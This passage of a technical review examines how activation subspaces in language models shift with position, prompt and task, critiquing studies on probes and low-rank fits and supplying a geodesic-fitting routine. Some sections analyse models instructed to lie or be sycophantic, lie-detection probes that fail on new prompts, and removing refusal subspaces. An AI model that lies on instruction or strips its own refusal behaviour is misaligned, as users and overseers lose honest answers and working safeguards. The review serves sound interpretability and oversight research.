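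With longer intervals between events, the timers took up to 51 values, but the number of dimensions needed for 90% of the variance between the averages rose only from 1.75 to 3.98, averaged over four models. The split-half angles were 10.6 to 14.5 degrees, compared with 50 to 78 degrees for shuffled labels. In a comparison of five Qwen3 models with three timer values, the angles were larger, at 17 to 27 degrees for language and 41 to 59 degrees for topic, compared with 84 to 86 degrees for shuffled labels. Language timers evidently have a reproducible subspace in these documents, but the topic plane is much less certain.

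These angles compare one half of the documents with the other half, and each fit pools sentences from all positions in a text. If the plane turned gradually along every document, both halves could still give the same average plane. Fitting the early and late sentences separately would test for this.

The model also might not use the plane. Moving an activation from one average to another changed the decoded timer value as intended in 94% of cases. But Zhang and Marin-Llobet tested one intervention on the model's output, moving the language timer from 1 to 2, and it had no consistent effect on which language the model predicted next beyond that of an equally large move along the topic timer.

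### Stable codes beneath changing activity

A monkey can hold one thing in working memory while the activity of the neurons involved keeps changing. To study how, neuroscientists use cross-time decoding, in which they train a decoder at one moment, test it at every other, and arrange the accuracies in a matrix. If accuracy is lower off the diagonal, the code has changed to some degree. *Static and dynamic coding in distinct cell types during associative learning* treats the size of the drop as a continuum between stable and dynamic codes.

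Murray, Bernacchia and colleagues (2016), in *Stable population coding for working memory coexists with heterogeneous neural dynamics*, analysed large populations of neurons in the prefrontal cortex. The activity of single neurons changed strongly over time, but the population as a whole represented the remembered feature stably. According to the review *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back*, a stable subspace matters because without one, any brain area reading the code would have to track how each neuron's meaning changed from moment to moment.

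Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, found dynamic coding while the animals perceived, encoded and responded to a stimulus, but the representational geometry (how the patterns for different stimuli lie relative to each other) remained stable throughout. A stable geometry, like a high CKA score, doesn't justify a fixed projection.

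*Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex* (Cavanagh, Towers and colleagues, 2018) compared four regions of the prefrontal cortex. It found that the population settled into a stable state during the delay, but with its tuning reversed relative to the period when the cue was visible. Like the reversed factuality direction, this reversal would mislead a decoder without requiring a new subspace. *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding* argues that a changing code is useful because it arises naturally when a network loads information into memory in the best way.

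The method is easy to apply to language models, given many texts with a label that persists, such as the language of an earlier quotation. One trains a decoder on tokens 100 to 150 of some texts, tests it on tokens 500 to 550 of others, and compares its accuracy with that of a decoder trained at the later position. Activations need to be centred separately at each position, because a shift in their mean can look like a change in how the label is encoded. For example, if two classes lie at $-1$ and $+1$ along the decoder's direction, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, accuracy is 98%. If both classes then shift by 1 in the same direction, accuracy falls to 75%, although their positions relative to the mean are unchanged. Accuracy well below chance suggests that the classes have swapped sides along the decoder's direction.

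The finding doesn't carry over to transformers, but there is a separate reason to expect something similar in them. Every attention head uses the same weights at every position, so a head that reads a label along one direction can keep reading it only if the label stays in that direction. If the label moves, other heads have to take over. This argument applies to information that later layers read repeatedly, but not to the directions of highest variance, which can change with every new paragraph even if the label's direction stays fixed.

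## How the subspace changes with prompt and task

Attention heads' weights are fixed, which is a reason to expect information to keep the same direction across prompts as well as along a text. But an instruction to lie can reverse the direction that separates true statements from false ones. Whether such a reversal requires a second subspace depends on how it happens.

### True and false under an instruction to lie

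Yang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether statements such as "Antananarivo is a name of a country" were true. The honest condition used a standard system prompt, and the lying condition used one of 156 differently worded instructions to give false answers. Starting at around layer 9, the cosine between the two conditions' factuality directions falls from near 1 to close to −1 in the late layers. All cosines are computed in the full 4,096 dimensions, so no projection affects them.

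Each cosine compares two conditions at one layer, so the curve might look the same whether only the lying direction turns across layers or the honest direction turns as well. The curve does establish that the effect of the instruction grows with depth.

The third column of the table gives the share of the lying condition's true–false difference that projection onto a line fitted to honest prompts keeps, measured in squared length. The last column gives the average share that the best single line keeps across the two conditions, $(1+|\cos\theta|)/2$.

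| Cosine between the two directions | Angle between the two lines | Kept by the honest line | Kept by the best shared line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 25% | 75% |
| 0 | 90° | 0% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 60° | 25% | 75% |
| −0.9 | 26° | 81% | 95% |
| −1 | 0° | 100% | 100% |

When the two directions are neither parallel nor fully reversed, a single line loses up to half of the difference between true and false, and only a plane holds both directions. A line fitted to honest prompts fails where the two directions are perpendicular. It works again near the output, but with true and false swapped.

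The same plane might even serve every layer. Suppose the activations contain a fixed direction $f$ for whether the statement is true and a perpendicular direction $g$ for whether the model is about to answer "True", with a strength $s_\ell$ that grows with depth. An honest model answers "True" to true statements and a lying one answers "False", so

$$\text{honest: } f+s_\ell\,g,\qquad \text{lying: } f-s_\ell\,g,\qquad \cos\theta_\ell=\frac{\lVert f\rVert^2-s_\ell^2\lVert g\rVert^2}{\lVert f\rVert^2+s_\ell^2\lVert g\rVert^2}.$$

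The cosine is 1 when the answer signal is absent, 0 when the two signals are equally strong, and −0.8 when the answer signal is three times as strong as the other. This reproduces the reported curve even though $f$ and $g$ keep the same directions at every layer. Yang and colleagues instead interpret the curve as showing that the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms its representation. The cosines are consistent with both explanations, but the same activations could be used to distinguish them. The average of the two directions at a layer estimates $f$, and half their difference estimates $s_\ell g$. Comparing each estimate across layers would show whether its direction stays the same.

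This account also makes the late reversal less surprising. The main analysis keeps only trials in which the model followed the instruction, so every true statement in the lying condition got the answer "False". Activations near the output reflect the next word, so the two directions have to point in roughly opposite ways there.

### Replications and a control that also rotates

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on three other tasks. In the sycophancy task, the system prompt told the model to agree with the user, who always stated a wrong opinion. In the spatial task, two people, Alice and Bob, faced each other across a table. The control question asked which side Alice saw an object on, and the other question asked the same about Bob, whose left and right are the reverse of Alice's. The third task, meant as a negative control, compared statements the model reliably judged correctly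 with statements it misjudged in at least eight of ten attempts.

They summarised each curve by the largest drop in cosine from any layer in the first half of the network to any layer in the second half. To test significance, they recomputed the drop 10,000 times with shuffled truth labels.

| Task | Prompt variants | Mean drop | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 148 | 1.45 | below 0.0001 |
| Spatial perspective | 20 | 1.40 | below 0.0001 |
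| Sycophancy | 97 | 1.16 | 0.63 |
| Hallucination | 20 | 0.88 | 0.0003 |

The spatial result supports the idea that the pattern isn't specific to truth. The other two rows fit poorly with the paper's conclusion that sycophancy involves a rotation and hallucination doesn't. More than half of the shuffles gave a drop as large as the one for sycophancy, while hallucination, the negative control, passed the test. The sycophancy prompts are also a problem because the user is always wrong. Every true statement therefore comes with the opinion that it is false, so the direction may partly encode what the user said.

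Two fixed signals could explain a smaller drop in the cosine for hallucination. Wrong answers reverse the answer signal just as lies do, but the truth signal is weak when the model doesn't know the fact. The cosine would then start near 0 and could fall by at most 1. However, Yang and colleagues point out that hallucinated statements form curved clouds, which a single difference of means describes poorly.

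One result fits this account badly. The answer signal should not reverse when the model answers truthfully, but six of the lying prompts mostly failed to make the model lie and still had a mean drop of 1.03. That figure is uncertain with so few prompts, and noise alone produces a positive drop because the measure is the largest of 256 differences.

Copying attention heads' outputs from lying runs into honest ones also helps locate the source of the lie. In a test with 20 lying prompts and up to 100 statements for each, most heads had little effect on the answer, and the influential ones were concentrated in layers 13 to 15. Replacing the outputs of a handful of these heads together reproduced most of the shift towards lying, and replacing more of them turned the factuality direction further. Replacing the outputs of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

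The paper infers only that the lie and the rotation have a common cause. These heads can't explain all of the rotation, because the cosine starts to fall at around layer 9 and a head in layer 13 can't affect earlier layers.

### Answers that change sides during a conversation

A conversation can reverse a factuality direction without any instruction to lie. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with each of the two possible answers already filled in, and recorded the activation at the answer word. "Yes" was the factual answer to half of the questions, so the word itself could not give the label away. They then trained a linear probe to separate factual from non-factual answers and added up, over questions $i$,

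$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\left[\phi(q_i,a_i^{+})-\phi(q_i,a_i^{-})\right],$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^{+}$ the factual answer and $a_i^{-}$ the other one. A negative margin means that the probe ranks the answers the wrong way round.

A factuality probe trained on questions without preceding conversation failed after a prompt declared an "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers. Its margin turned negative, as did that of a similar probe for ethical questions. The probes may have learned to detect the answer the model was likely to give, which is usually the factual one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new factuality probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, to find a direction that worked in both cases.

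The new direction was still unreliable in two other conversations, one in which the model discusses its own consciousness and one in which it ends up describing itself as a god. Other models had written the model's side of both, and Gemma only processed the text. Basic science questions stayed roughly in order, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The second conversation is better evidence, because the first involves questions whose correct answers are disputed, such as "Do you experience qualia?" A consciousness conversation held with Gemma itself had a similar effect, while a science-fiction story presented as a story had a much weaker one. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the representations swung back and forth.

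Late in the conversation, the probe still ranks general questions correctly, but the order of another kind of question reverses along the same direction. Flipping the probe's sign would not repair it, because the general questions would then be wrong. Retraining it on general questions would not help, since it already ranks those correctly.

The margin measures how points move along a fixed line, so it doesn't show that factuality has moved to a different line. A second probe, trained late in the conversation on questions about its topic, could test whether it has. If the second probe's direction were opposite to the first's, both would still lie on the same line, and only the labels would need changing.

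Context also acts at a different depth in the conversations than in the lying experiment. In the lying experiment, the two conditions agree in the layers where true and false first separate, then diverge in later layers. In the conversations, the reversal is already present about a third of the way through the network, where a probe can first detect factuality, and it changes little after that. Perhaps a long conversation settles how the model treats a topic before the question arrives, while an instruction to lie acts mostly on the answer. This is only a guess, because the two studies also differ in model and token position.

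### One addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours

Different tasks can share a subspace even when their activations look different in a PCA plot. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B does ordinary sums and answers questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "what month is six months after August?"

They fitted a separate subspace for each task, chosen for its effect on the answer. Their method, distributed alignment search, trains an orthonormal basis $R$ so that copying the component inside it from one prompt to another,

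$$h=h_o+RR^\top(h_c-h_o),$$

changes the answer as an assumed account of the calculation predicts. Here $h_o$ is the original activation and $h_c$ the one from the other prompt. For example, copying the month from a question about October into "two months after April" should produce "December". The subspaces had up to 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and sums.

The month, weekday and hour tasks gave similar results. At the last token, swapping the starting value was over 95% accurate just before the feed-forward part of layer 18. For months, the accuracy fell by about 80 percentage points immediately after that part, while swapping the result using its own subspace began to work. Feucht and colleagues infer that layer 18 adds the two numbers in every task, so that August plus six gives 14, and that later layers turn 14 into February.

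Patching between tasks supports this. Patching the result of $6+8$ into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as often as it answers month questions correctly without patching. Patching from months into sums produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large. However, these patches used the combined span of both tasks' subspaces, so they don't show that the subspace for sums would work alone.

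A further experiment by Feucht and colleagues comes closer to that test. They trained probes only on sums, to predict the sine and cosine of the result for periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which act somewhat like digits. Moving activations along these directions changed the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours as intended. The result is weaker because the movement had to be ten times the natural size, and because they chose the periods for each task by their overlap with that task's own subspace.

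PCA would have been misleading on the same prompts. Months lie on a circle at the token that names the month, but at the last token, a search within the top five principal components finds no reliable circle until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the answer can be swapped. Someone who fitted a plane to each task at those layers would see one circle of twelve months and another of seven days. They would have missed the shared calculation at layer 18 and might conclude that the tasks use separate geometry.

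The overlap between the tasks' subspaces also peaks at similar layers. Chance overlap for two 16-dimensional subspaces in this model is 0.004, which is easy to exceed. A stricter reference would be the overlap between the subspaces found by two searches on separate halves of one task's prompts.

### Do different kinds of refusal need different subspaces?

*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) provides a similar reference for its results on refusal, and the results look different when compared with it. The researchers studied five kinds of request that models tend to refuse, including requests for harmful, sexual and copyrighted material. They gave the model each request once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to refuse, then took the difference between the two last-token activations. After removing two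 directions that tracked the model's decision to refuse, they fitted a plane to the differences for each kind of request.

The planes overlapped far more than random planes, which had an overlap of about 0.0005. The table also shows how closely planes agreed when refitted to bootstrap samples of the same kind of request, and how much removing a plane changed the model's preference between refusing and complying on held-out requests, measured in nats (natural-log units).

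| Model | Overlap between kinds | Overlap of refits of one kind | Effect of removing a kind's own plane | Effect of removing another kind's plane | Effect of removing a random plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.67 | 0.69 | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.27 | 0.40 | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

Sharma and colleagues call the planes highly reproducible because the refits agree hundreds of times better than chance. But in Llama and Mistral, planes for different kinds of request agree about as well as refits for a single kind, so these figures give no reason to think that the kinds need separate planes. Only Gemma shows a gap. The comparison is rough because the first column averages over the last twelve layers and the second comes from one of them. Each fit also used only about 60 requests, few enough that the repeated samples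 in a bootstrap could distort it.

The held-out effects are consistent with this, since removing another kind's plane has 91–96% of the effect of removing a kind's own. Part of this similarity may come from the procedure, which deletes the whole component in the plane, including the average that all prompts share. Deleting that average shifts every prompt by the same amount. Results from a second set of requests, taken from existing jailbreak collections, look like such a shift. In Gemma, removing the plane for sexual content lowered the preference for refusing by 3.7 to 4.2 nats for all eight kinds of request, while removing the plane for disinformation raised it by 0.5 to 0.8 nats for all eight. Replacing the component with its average instead of zero would show how much of the effect remains without the shift.

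The random planes are a weak control for the same reason. A random plane contains about 0.05% of an activation's squared length, so removing it hardly changes anything.

Overlap correlated only weakly with the size of the side effects (rank correlation 0.24 over all pairs). The study measured overlap after removing the decision directions but intervened with planes that still contained them. Planes with little else in common could therefore have similar effects through those directions.

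### The subspaces of whole texts

The forum post *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space* (tailcalled, 2024) reported that the subspaces for different texts overlap no more than chance. The experiment pooled one text's activations from all layers, kept the $n$ leading directions, and restricted every layer's update to them. For a short text about the meaning of life, the model needed 1,886 of the 4,096 dimensions to assign the text the same probability as it did without the restriction. Among four texts, the pairwise overlaps matched those of random subspaces to within about 1%.

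The author describes this as "kind of a null result" and suggests that pooling the layers may have hidden their differences. The method would also miss the shared directions that matter for a low-rank projection. Two random subspaces of this size have an expected sum of squared cosines of 868. If 40 directions were identical in the two texts and the rest were random, the expected sum would be 880, which is 1.4% higher.

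The size of the subspace mostly reflects the length of the text. About 70 tokens at 32 layers give some 2,300 vectors, which cannot span more than 2,300 dimensions.

A larger sample of 1,291 generated texts, many of them mathematics exercises, suggests that texts do share directions. For each direction, tailcalled counted how many of the texts' subspaces contained it. If the subspaces were random, every count would be within about 36 of the average. The actual counts ranged from about 625 to almost all 1,291.

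### How the estimator changes a language subspace

Even for one set of prompts and one property, more than one subspace can be fitted. *Beyond Accuracy* used mathematics problems translated into eleven languages to compare several ways of finding the directions that distinguish those languages in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One method averages the activations for each language and takes the leading directions among the averages. Another subtracts each problem's mean over its translations, scales the residuals to equal length and applies PCA. A third is ordinary PCA with no language labels.

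To compare them, the study took the change in activation from one translation of a problem to another and measured what share of its squared length lay in each 10-dimensional subspace. It also trained a classifier to recognise the language, then retested it on new activations with the subspace removed. The table shows two of the models, GLM-Z1-9B and R1-Distill-7B, near the depth where the shares are lowest.

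| Subspace | GLM-Z1: share of translation change | GLM-Z1: accuracy after removal | R1-Distill: share of translation change | R1-Distill: accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language averages | 33% | 34% | 24% | 95% |
| Differences within problems | 40% | 49% | 30% | 93% |
| PCA without labels | 35% | 29% | 27% | 99% |

Ordinary PCA captured slightly more of the translation change than the language averages did, so capturing a large share of that change does not show that a subspace is specific to language. In GLM-Z1, removing the subspace that held most of the change disturbed the classifier least. In R1-Distill, removing any of the subspaces did little harm.

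None of the subspaces contained all the information about language. After a subspace was removed, a retrained classifier was still at least 99.7% accurate in every test, compared with 9% for guessing. Subspaces with more dimensions captured more of the change, but the retrained classifier still succeeded. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, going from 10 to 100 dimensions raised the share captured from 48% to 74%.

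Editing the subspace while Qwen2.5-7B processed the text of a problem gave a different ranking. The edits weakened the language directions in middle layers and strengthened them in later ones. The 10-dimensional edit with the best accuracy raised the share of correct answers from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the share of responses in the language of the problem fell from 99.8% to 80.6%. The share of responses that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. A one-dimensional edit raised that share to 64.2%, the best of 37 settings, though it was chosen and tested on the same problems.

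Removing language from the reasoning may explain little of the accuracy gain. With worked examples in Chinese and no editing, accuracy on problems in nine other languages rose by 3.4 points, and nearly all the answers were in the wrong language.

### Using a projection on new prompts

Projection cannot increase the distance between activations, so if paths from new prompts separate in a projection fitted to other prompts, their activations also differ in the full space. Paths that coincide in the projection may still differ in the directions it discards, so one has to check how much of the new prompts' variance it keeps before concluding that the paths are the same.

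That share can fall considerably when the task changes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, subspaces fitted to language averages from competition mathematics problems captured 42–59% of the translation change on held-out problems of the same kind, but only 24–45% on grade-school problems. The fits for the grade-school test used twice as many problems, so noisier estimates don't explain the drop, but grade-school problems may be harder to compress.

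Classifiers built on a projection lose accuracy in a similar way. Yang and colleagues projected each layer onto three directions, for the truth of the statement, the instruction to lie and the success of the lie, and trained a classifier to tell honest answers, successful lies and failed lies apart. Its accuracy was 90% with familiar system prompts and 77% with new wordings, compared with 33% for guessing. On prompts that never mention lying but give the model a reason to lie, such as a salesperson's commission, it was 68% accurate, while a classifier trained on such prompts reached 82%. The old directions are still informative, but a user who needs the extra 14 points has to fit again on the new kind of prompt.

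A few dozen labelled examples from the new prompts are enough to detect a reversed direction, which can't be detected from retained variance. This works only if the examples are of the kind one wants to study. In the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues studied, checking with general science questions would have missed the reversal.

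## Models between one fixed basis and many separate ones

Fitting a new basis for each kind of prompt discards what the prompts have in common, but a single global basis ignores their differences. Models between these extremes vary in what they allow to change from segment to segment: a few extra directions, the angle of the basis, the rule by which points move, or the whole map into a shared set of coordinates.

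The parameter counts below use the earlier example of 32 segments in 4,096 dimensions at rank 40. One global subspace has 162,240 parameters, and 32 separate ones have 5.19 million.

### A shared core with a remainder for each segment

The simplest compromise projects every segment onto a common core and adds a few directions of the segment's own:

$$\hat x=\mu_s+V_0V_0^\top(x-\mu_s)+W_sW_s^\top(x-\mu_s),\qquad V_0^\top W_s=0 .$$

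$V_0$ holds $k_0$ core directions and $W_s$ holds $m$ directions specific to segment $s$. The pooled PCA gives the core directions. Subtracting each vector's projection onto them, then running a separate PCA on what is left in each segment, gives the specific ones. Specifying all the bases takes $k_0(d-k_0)+Sm(d-k_0-m)$ numbers. With 30 core directions and 10 specific ones per segment, that is 1.42 million, about a quarter as many as separate bases need.

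A path through all the segments can be plotted in the 30 core coordinates. The ten segment-specific coordinates can't be compared across segments, but the extra variance they explain shows how far a segment departs from the rest. The split between core and segment-specific coordinates has to be chosen by cross-validation, because at the same total rank, a model with more segment-specific coordinates never fits the training data worse.

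These models typically fail by choosing a core that the segments don't share. Suppose segment A has variance 6 along $a$ and 2 along $c$, and segment B has variance 5 along $b$ and 2 along $c$. Only $c$ is common to both, but the pooled variances along $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 3, 2.5 and 2, so a one-dimensional core picks $a$. If each segment then adds one direction of its own, A keeps all its variance and B keeps 71%. With $c$ as the core, both would keep all their variance.

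Averaging the segments' projection matrices $V_sV_s^\top$ instead of their covariances avoids this. The average has eigenvalue 1 along $c$ and 0.5 along $a$ and $b$, so the leading direction is $c$, which both subspaces contain. But weak, noisy directions near the rank cutoff count as much as strong ones.

In 1984 the statistician Bernhard Flury proposed a stricter kind of sharing, common principal components, in which the segments share every direction and only the variances differ:

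$$C_s=B\Lambda_sB^\top .$$

Here $B$ is one rotation for all segments and $\Lambda_s$ is a diagonal matrix of variances. The usual algorithm rotates pairs of directions until every segment's covariance matrix is as nearly diagonal as possible. In 4,096 dimensions, $B$ alone needs 8.4 million numbers, more than the separate subspaces need, because it describes all the directions, not just the leading 40. $B$ needs only 4,950 numbers within a global basis of 100 directions.

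Parts of a text can share the same principal components and still have different best low-rank subspaces. The earlier example, in which the variances changed along three fixed directions, fits Flury's model exactly, but the best planes for its two parts differ. In such a case, a global basis of slightly higher rank is simpler than separate bases.

Shrinkage is a third way to share. It blends each segment's covariance with the global one before taking the leading directions:

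$$C_s(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,C_s+\alpha\,\bar C .$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives separate bases and setting it to 1 gives the global basis. The nominal count is still 5.19 million, but the bases have less freedom as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Segments with few tokens need more shrinkage. One simple rule is $\alpha_s=n_0/(n_0+n_s)$, where $n_s$ is the number of tokens in the segment and $n_0$ is chosen on held-out documents.

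Blending can fail because the leading direction can switch abruptly. If a segment has variance 4 along one direction and the global covariance has variance 1 along a perpendicular one, the leading direction doesn't move until $\alpha$ reaches 0.8, then jumps by 90 degrees.

### A basis that turns steadily

If the subspace drifts from segment to segment, a better model is a basis that turns. The simplest turning path is a geodesic, the shortest route between two subspaces, much as a great circle is the shortest route between two cities. Blocker, Raja and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Subspace Estimation with Grassmannian Geodesics*, write it as

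$$U(t)=H\cos(\Theta t)+Y\sin(\Theta t),\qquad H^\top Y=0,\quad 0\le t\le 1 .$$

The $k$ columns of $H$ are a basis for the starting subspace, and the columns of $Y$ are the directions they turn towards. The diagonal matrix $\Theta$ holds the angle each column has turned through by the end. For a line that sweeps evenly through 90 degrees, a geodesic with $k=1$ keeps all of the variance, while the best fixed line keeps 82%.

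The starting subspace takes $k(d-k)$ numbers to specify, and the direction and speed of turning take another $k(d-k)$. The total, $2k(d-k)$, is 324,480 in the example, and it would be the same with 3,000 segments instead of 32.

That saving is less impressive when compared with a larger fixed basis. The columns of $H$ and $Y$ together span at most $2k$ dimensions, so a global basis of rank 80 contains the whole geodesic and takes 321,280 numbers. The geodesic does need fewer coefficients, describing each token with 40 numbers instead of 80. The same limit provides a quick test, because no single geodesic can fit the bases of all the segments if together they need clearly more than 80 dimensions.

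Blocker and colleagues fit the model by alternating between two steps. The first updates $H$ and $Y$ together through the SVD of a $d\times 2k$ matrix, and the second updates each angle separately. Neither step can increase the reconstruction error, but the process can settle on a poor solution. In their simulations, it found the true endpoints in the vast majority of runs. The version below tries a grid of angles in the second step.

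```python
import numpy as np

def geodesic(X, t, k, iters=200):   # X: centred, scaled (n, d) arrays
    grid = np.linspace(-np.pi/2, np.pi/2, 361)
    Q = np.linalg.svd(np.vstack(X), full_matrices=False)[2][:2*k].T
    H, Y, th = Q[:, :k], Q[:, k:], np.full(k, 0.5)
    for _ in range(iters):
        M, gain = 0, 0
        for x, s in zip(X, t):
            c, n = np.cos(th*s), np.sin(th*s)
            g = x.T @ (x @ (H*c + Y*n))
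            M = M + np.hstack([g*c, g*n])
        W, _, Vt = np.linalg.svd(M, full_matrices=False)
        H, Y = np.hsplit(W @ Vt, 2)
        for x, s in zip(X, t):
            a, b = x @ H, x @ Y
            c, n = np.cos(grid*s)[:, None], np.sin(grid*s)[:, None]
            gain = (gain + c*c*(a*a).sum(0) + n*n*(b*b).sum(0)
                    + 2*c*n*(a*b).sum(0))
        th = grid[gain.argmax(0)]
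    return H, Y, th                 # basis at time s: H*cos(th*s) + Y*sin(th*s)
```

A geodesic can be fitted to segments that are too short to fit separately. A separate rank-$k$ fit needs at least $k$ vectors in the segment, but in simulations with 40 dimensions and one vector per time point, Blocker and colleagues recovered the path from about $2k$ vectors in total. The noise in those simulations was only a hundred-thousandth of the signal, so activations would need far more vectors.

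One constant turn is too rigid for many trajectories because all the angles grow in proportion to $t$, so one direction can't turn early and another late. For layers, equally spaced times also imply that the subspace turns as fast in the middle of the network as at the ends, which most of the layer studies contradict. Spacing the times by the measured angle between neighbouring layers helps with this uneven speed, provided those angles exceed the sampling noise. It doesn't help if the path keeps entering new dimensions, as when a line turns from $e_1$ to $e_2$ and then to $e_3$, because no single plane contains that path.

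*Subspace Tracking with Dynamical Models on the Grassmannian* (Saad-Falcon, Ancelin and Romberg, 2024) simulates five transmitters moving at random in front of 64 antennas. The signals occupy a ten-dimensional subspace, and a single geodesic captures only part of the subspace's motion.

A piecewise geodesic, which changes direction at chosen points called knots, can approximate any continuously changing subspace. If the pieces join, each knot adds one more subspace, so three pieces require 648,960 numbers. Blocker and colleagues assume that the knots are known. Searching for them leads to the same false discoveries as with change-point windows. A model with a knot at every segment is equivalent to one with a separate basis for each segment.

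Saad-Falcon and colleagues avoid knots. They fit one subspace per segment but charge a price for abrupt changes. With $P_s=V_sV_s^\top$, they minimise

$$\sum_s\lVert X_s-P_sX_s\rVert_F^2+\lambda\sum_s\lVert P_{s+1}-P_s\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where the columns of $X_s$ are the segment's centred vectors. A small $\lambda$ gives separate bases and a very large one gives a single fixed basis. Replacing the last term by $\lVert P_{s+2}-2P_{s+1}+P_s\rVert_F^2$ penalises changes in the rate of turning instead, so a large $\lambda$ gives something close to one geodesic. This version followed the antenna signals consistently. The nominal count is that of separate bases, and gradient descent fits all of them at once, starting from ordinary SVD fits.

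Smoothing of this kind works worst at the ends of the sequence, where a segment has neighbours on only one side. In a simulation with a slowly turning subspace, the error rose at both ends. This is a problem when the segments are layers, because the subspace seems to change most in the first and last layers.

Online trackers update a single basis as each new vector arrives. Many of them in effect follow a running covariance,

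$$C_t=\beta\,C_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,x_tx_t^\top ,$$

without ever storing it, so they need only the memory for one basis. The forgetting factor $\beta$ trades noise against delay. With $\beta=0.99$, the weights amount to about 199 equally weighted tokens, and in the earlier one-direction example the estimate would lie about 59 degrees from a direction that never moves. With $\beta=0.999$ the error falls to about 26 degrees, but the average token in the estimate is then 1,000 positions old.

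Blocker and colleagues point out that nobody has proved how accurate most trackers are while the subspace is moving. The theory for one of them, PETRELS, assumes the subspace changes at one instant and then stays fixed long enough for the algorithm to catch up. Trackers suit data that arrives live, but a researcher who already has the whole text can do better with a method that uses both earlier and later tokens.

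### One basis with changing rules of movement

A path can change character without leaving its subspace. A switching linear dynamical system keeps the basis $V$ fixed and lets the projected point $z_t=V^\top h_t$ follow one of $R$ linear rules, or regimes:

$$z_{t+1}=A_{r_t}z_t+b_{r_t}+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \Pr(r_{t+1}=j\mid r_t=i)=T_{ij} .$$

The regime $r_t$ is hidden, so the usual fitting method is expectation–maximisation. It alternates between estimating the probability of each regime at each step and refitting each regime's rule by regression, weighted by those probabilities. With four regimes in 40 dimensions, the model has 9,852 parameters in addition to the basis, including each regime's noise covariance.

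Carson and Reisizadeh's model of step-by-step reasoning is such a system, with four regimes in 40 directions that hold about half of the variance. In their main result, it explains 68% of the variance of the next state on held-out data, compared with 51% for one linear model. That 17-point gain is close to the 16-point gain they report over a single rule in the same 40 directions.

Some of that gain could come from how they infer the regimes. They define the regime probabilities at step $t$ from the states up to $t$, but mention computing them with an algorithm that normally uses the whole sequence. If the algorithm used the whole sequence here, the state to be predicted helped select the rule that predicts it. Choosing between two offsets after seeing the outcome explains 64% of the variance of Gaussian noise in one dimension. In 40 dimensions with equal noise in each, it explains only 1.6%,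 so this leak would matter mainly if the unpredictable part of each step lay in a few directions.

Carson and Reisizadeh also apply a system fitted to one model to the activations of another, and it is unclear how one basis could work for both. A basis for Llama-2-70B has columns of 8,192 numbers, while an activation in Mistral-7B has 4,096, so the basis can't project it. Presumably each model has its own PCA and the transfer matches components by rank, but then the first coordinates of the two models share only their rank.

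Yet the system fitted to Llama-2-70B on grade-school mathematics explained 48% of the variance in Mistral-7B on the same task, and 37% on another. A rule that ignores directions could do about as well if each coordinate has a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 with its previous value, because multiplying the previous value by that correlation explains 36–49% of the variance in any basis. Randomly rotating Mistral-7B's 40 coordinates before the test would show whether the directions contribute to the result.

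It is also unclear how the basis was computed. The main text describes a PCA of the sentence-end states, but the appendix describes a PCA of the changes from one sentence to the next, which favours directions along which the state changes most between sentences. The appendix gives a relative error of 0.50 for 40 directions. By the appendix's own formula, those directions capture 75% of the variance, not 50%.

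If the basis does hold half of the variance, 68% of that half is 34% of the total. The missing half can also create regimes that don't exist in the full space. Suppose one kept coordinate $z$ and one discarded coordinate $w$ follow a single linear rule,

$$z_{t+1}=0.5\,z_t+w_t,\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t ,$$

and $w$ is $+1$ in some texts and $-1$ in others. Someone who sees only $z$ will find two perfectly persistent regimes, $0.5z+1$ and $0.5z-1$. In activations, $w$ could be the topic or the layout of the text. Since the study's data come from eight language models and several tasks, some of its four regimes might likewise distinguish models or tasks and not phases of reasoning. Refitting at higher ranks would help to check this, because regimes of this kind should merge once the basis includes the missing coordinate.

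Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, use the same kind of switching system. They compare four base models with versions trained to reason at length, recording one layer's activations at the last token of each sentence. Instead of PCA, they use CEBRA, an encoder trained to place neighbouring sentences from one solution close together and to push apart sentences that are distant or come from different problems.

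Part of their case is theoretical. A switching system predicts badly when it confuses two regimes, and they derive the limit

$$\text{prediction error}\le\text{noise}+(R-1)\,e^{-B}M ,$$

where $B$ measures how distinct the two most similar regimes are and $M$ is the largest gap between the regimes' predictions. PCA looks for variance, which need not separate regimes. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that CEBRA predicts better exactly when it makes the last term smaller, which happened in 16 of 24 cases for reasoning models and 4 of 16 for base models. That doesn't follow, because a lower upper limit on an error doesn't imply a lower error. The noise term can also differ between the two embeddings.

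Their experiments are more persuasive. With PCA coordinates, the fitted system tended to break solutions into many short-lived regimes, but it still showed the difference between base and reasoning models, so PCA had kept the main effect.

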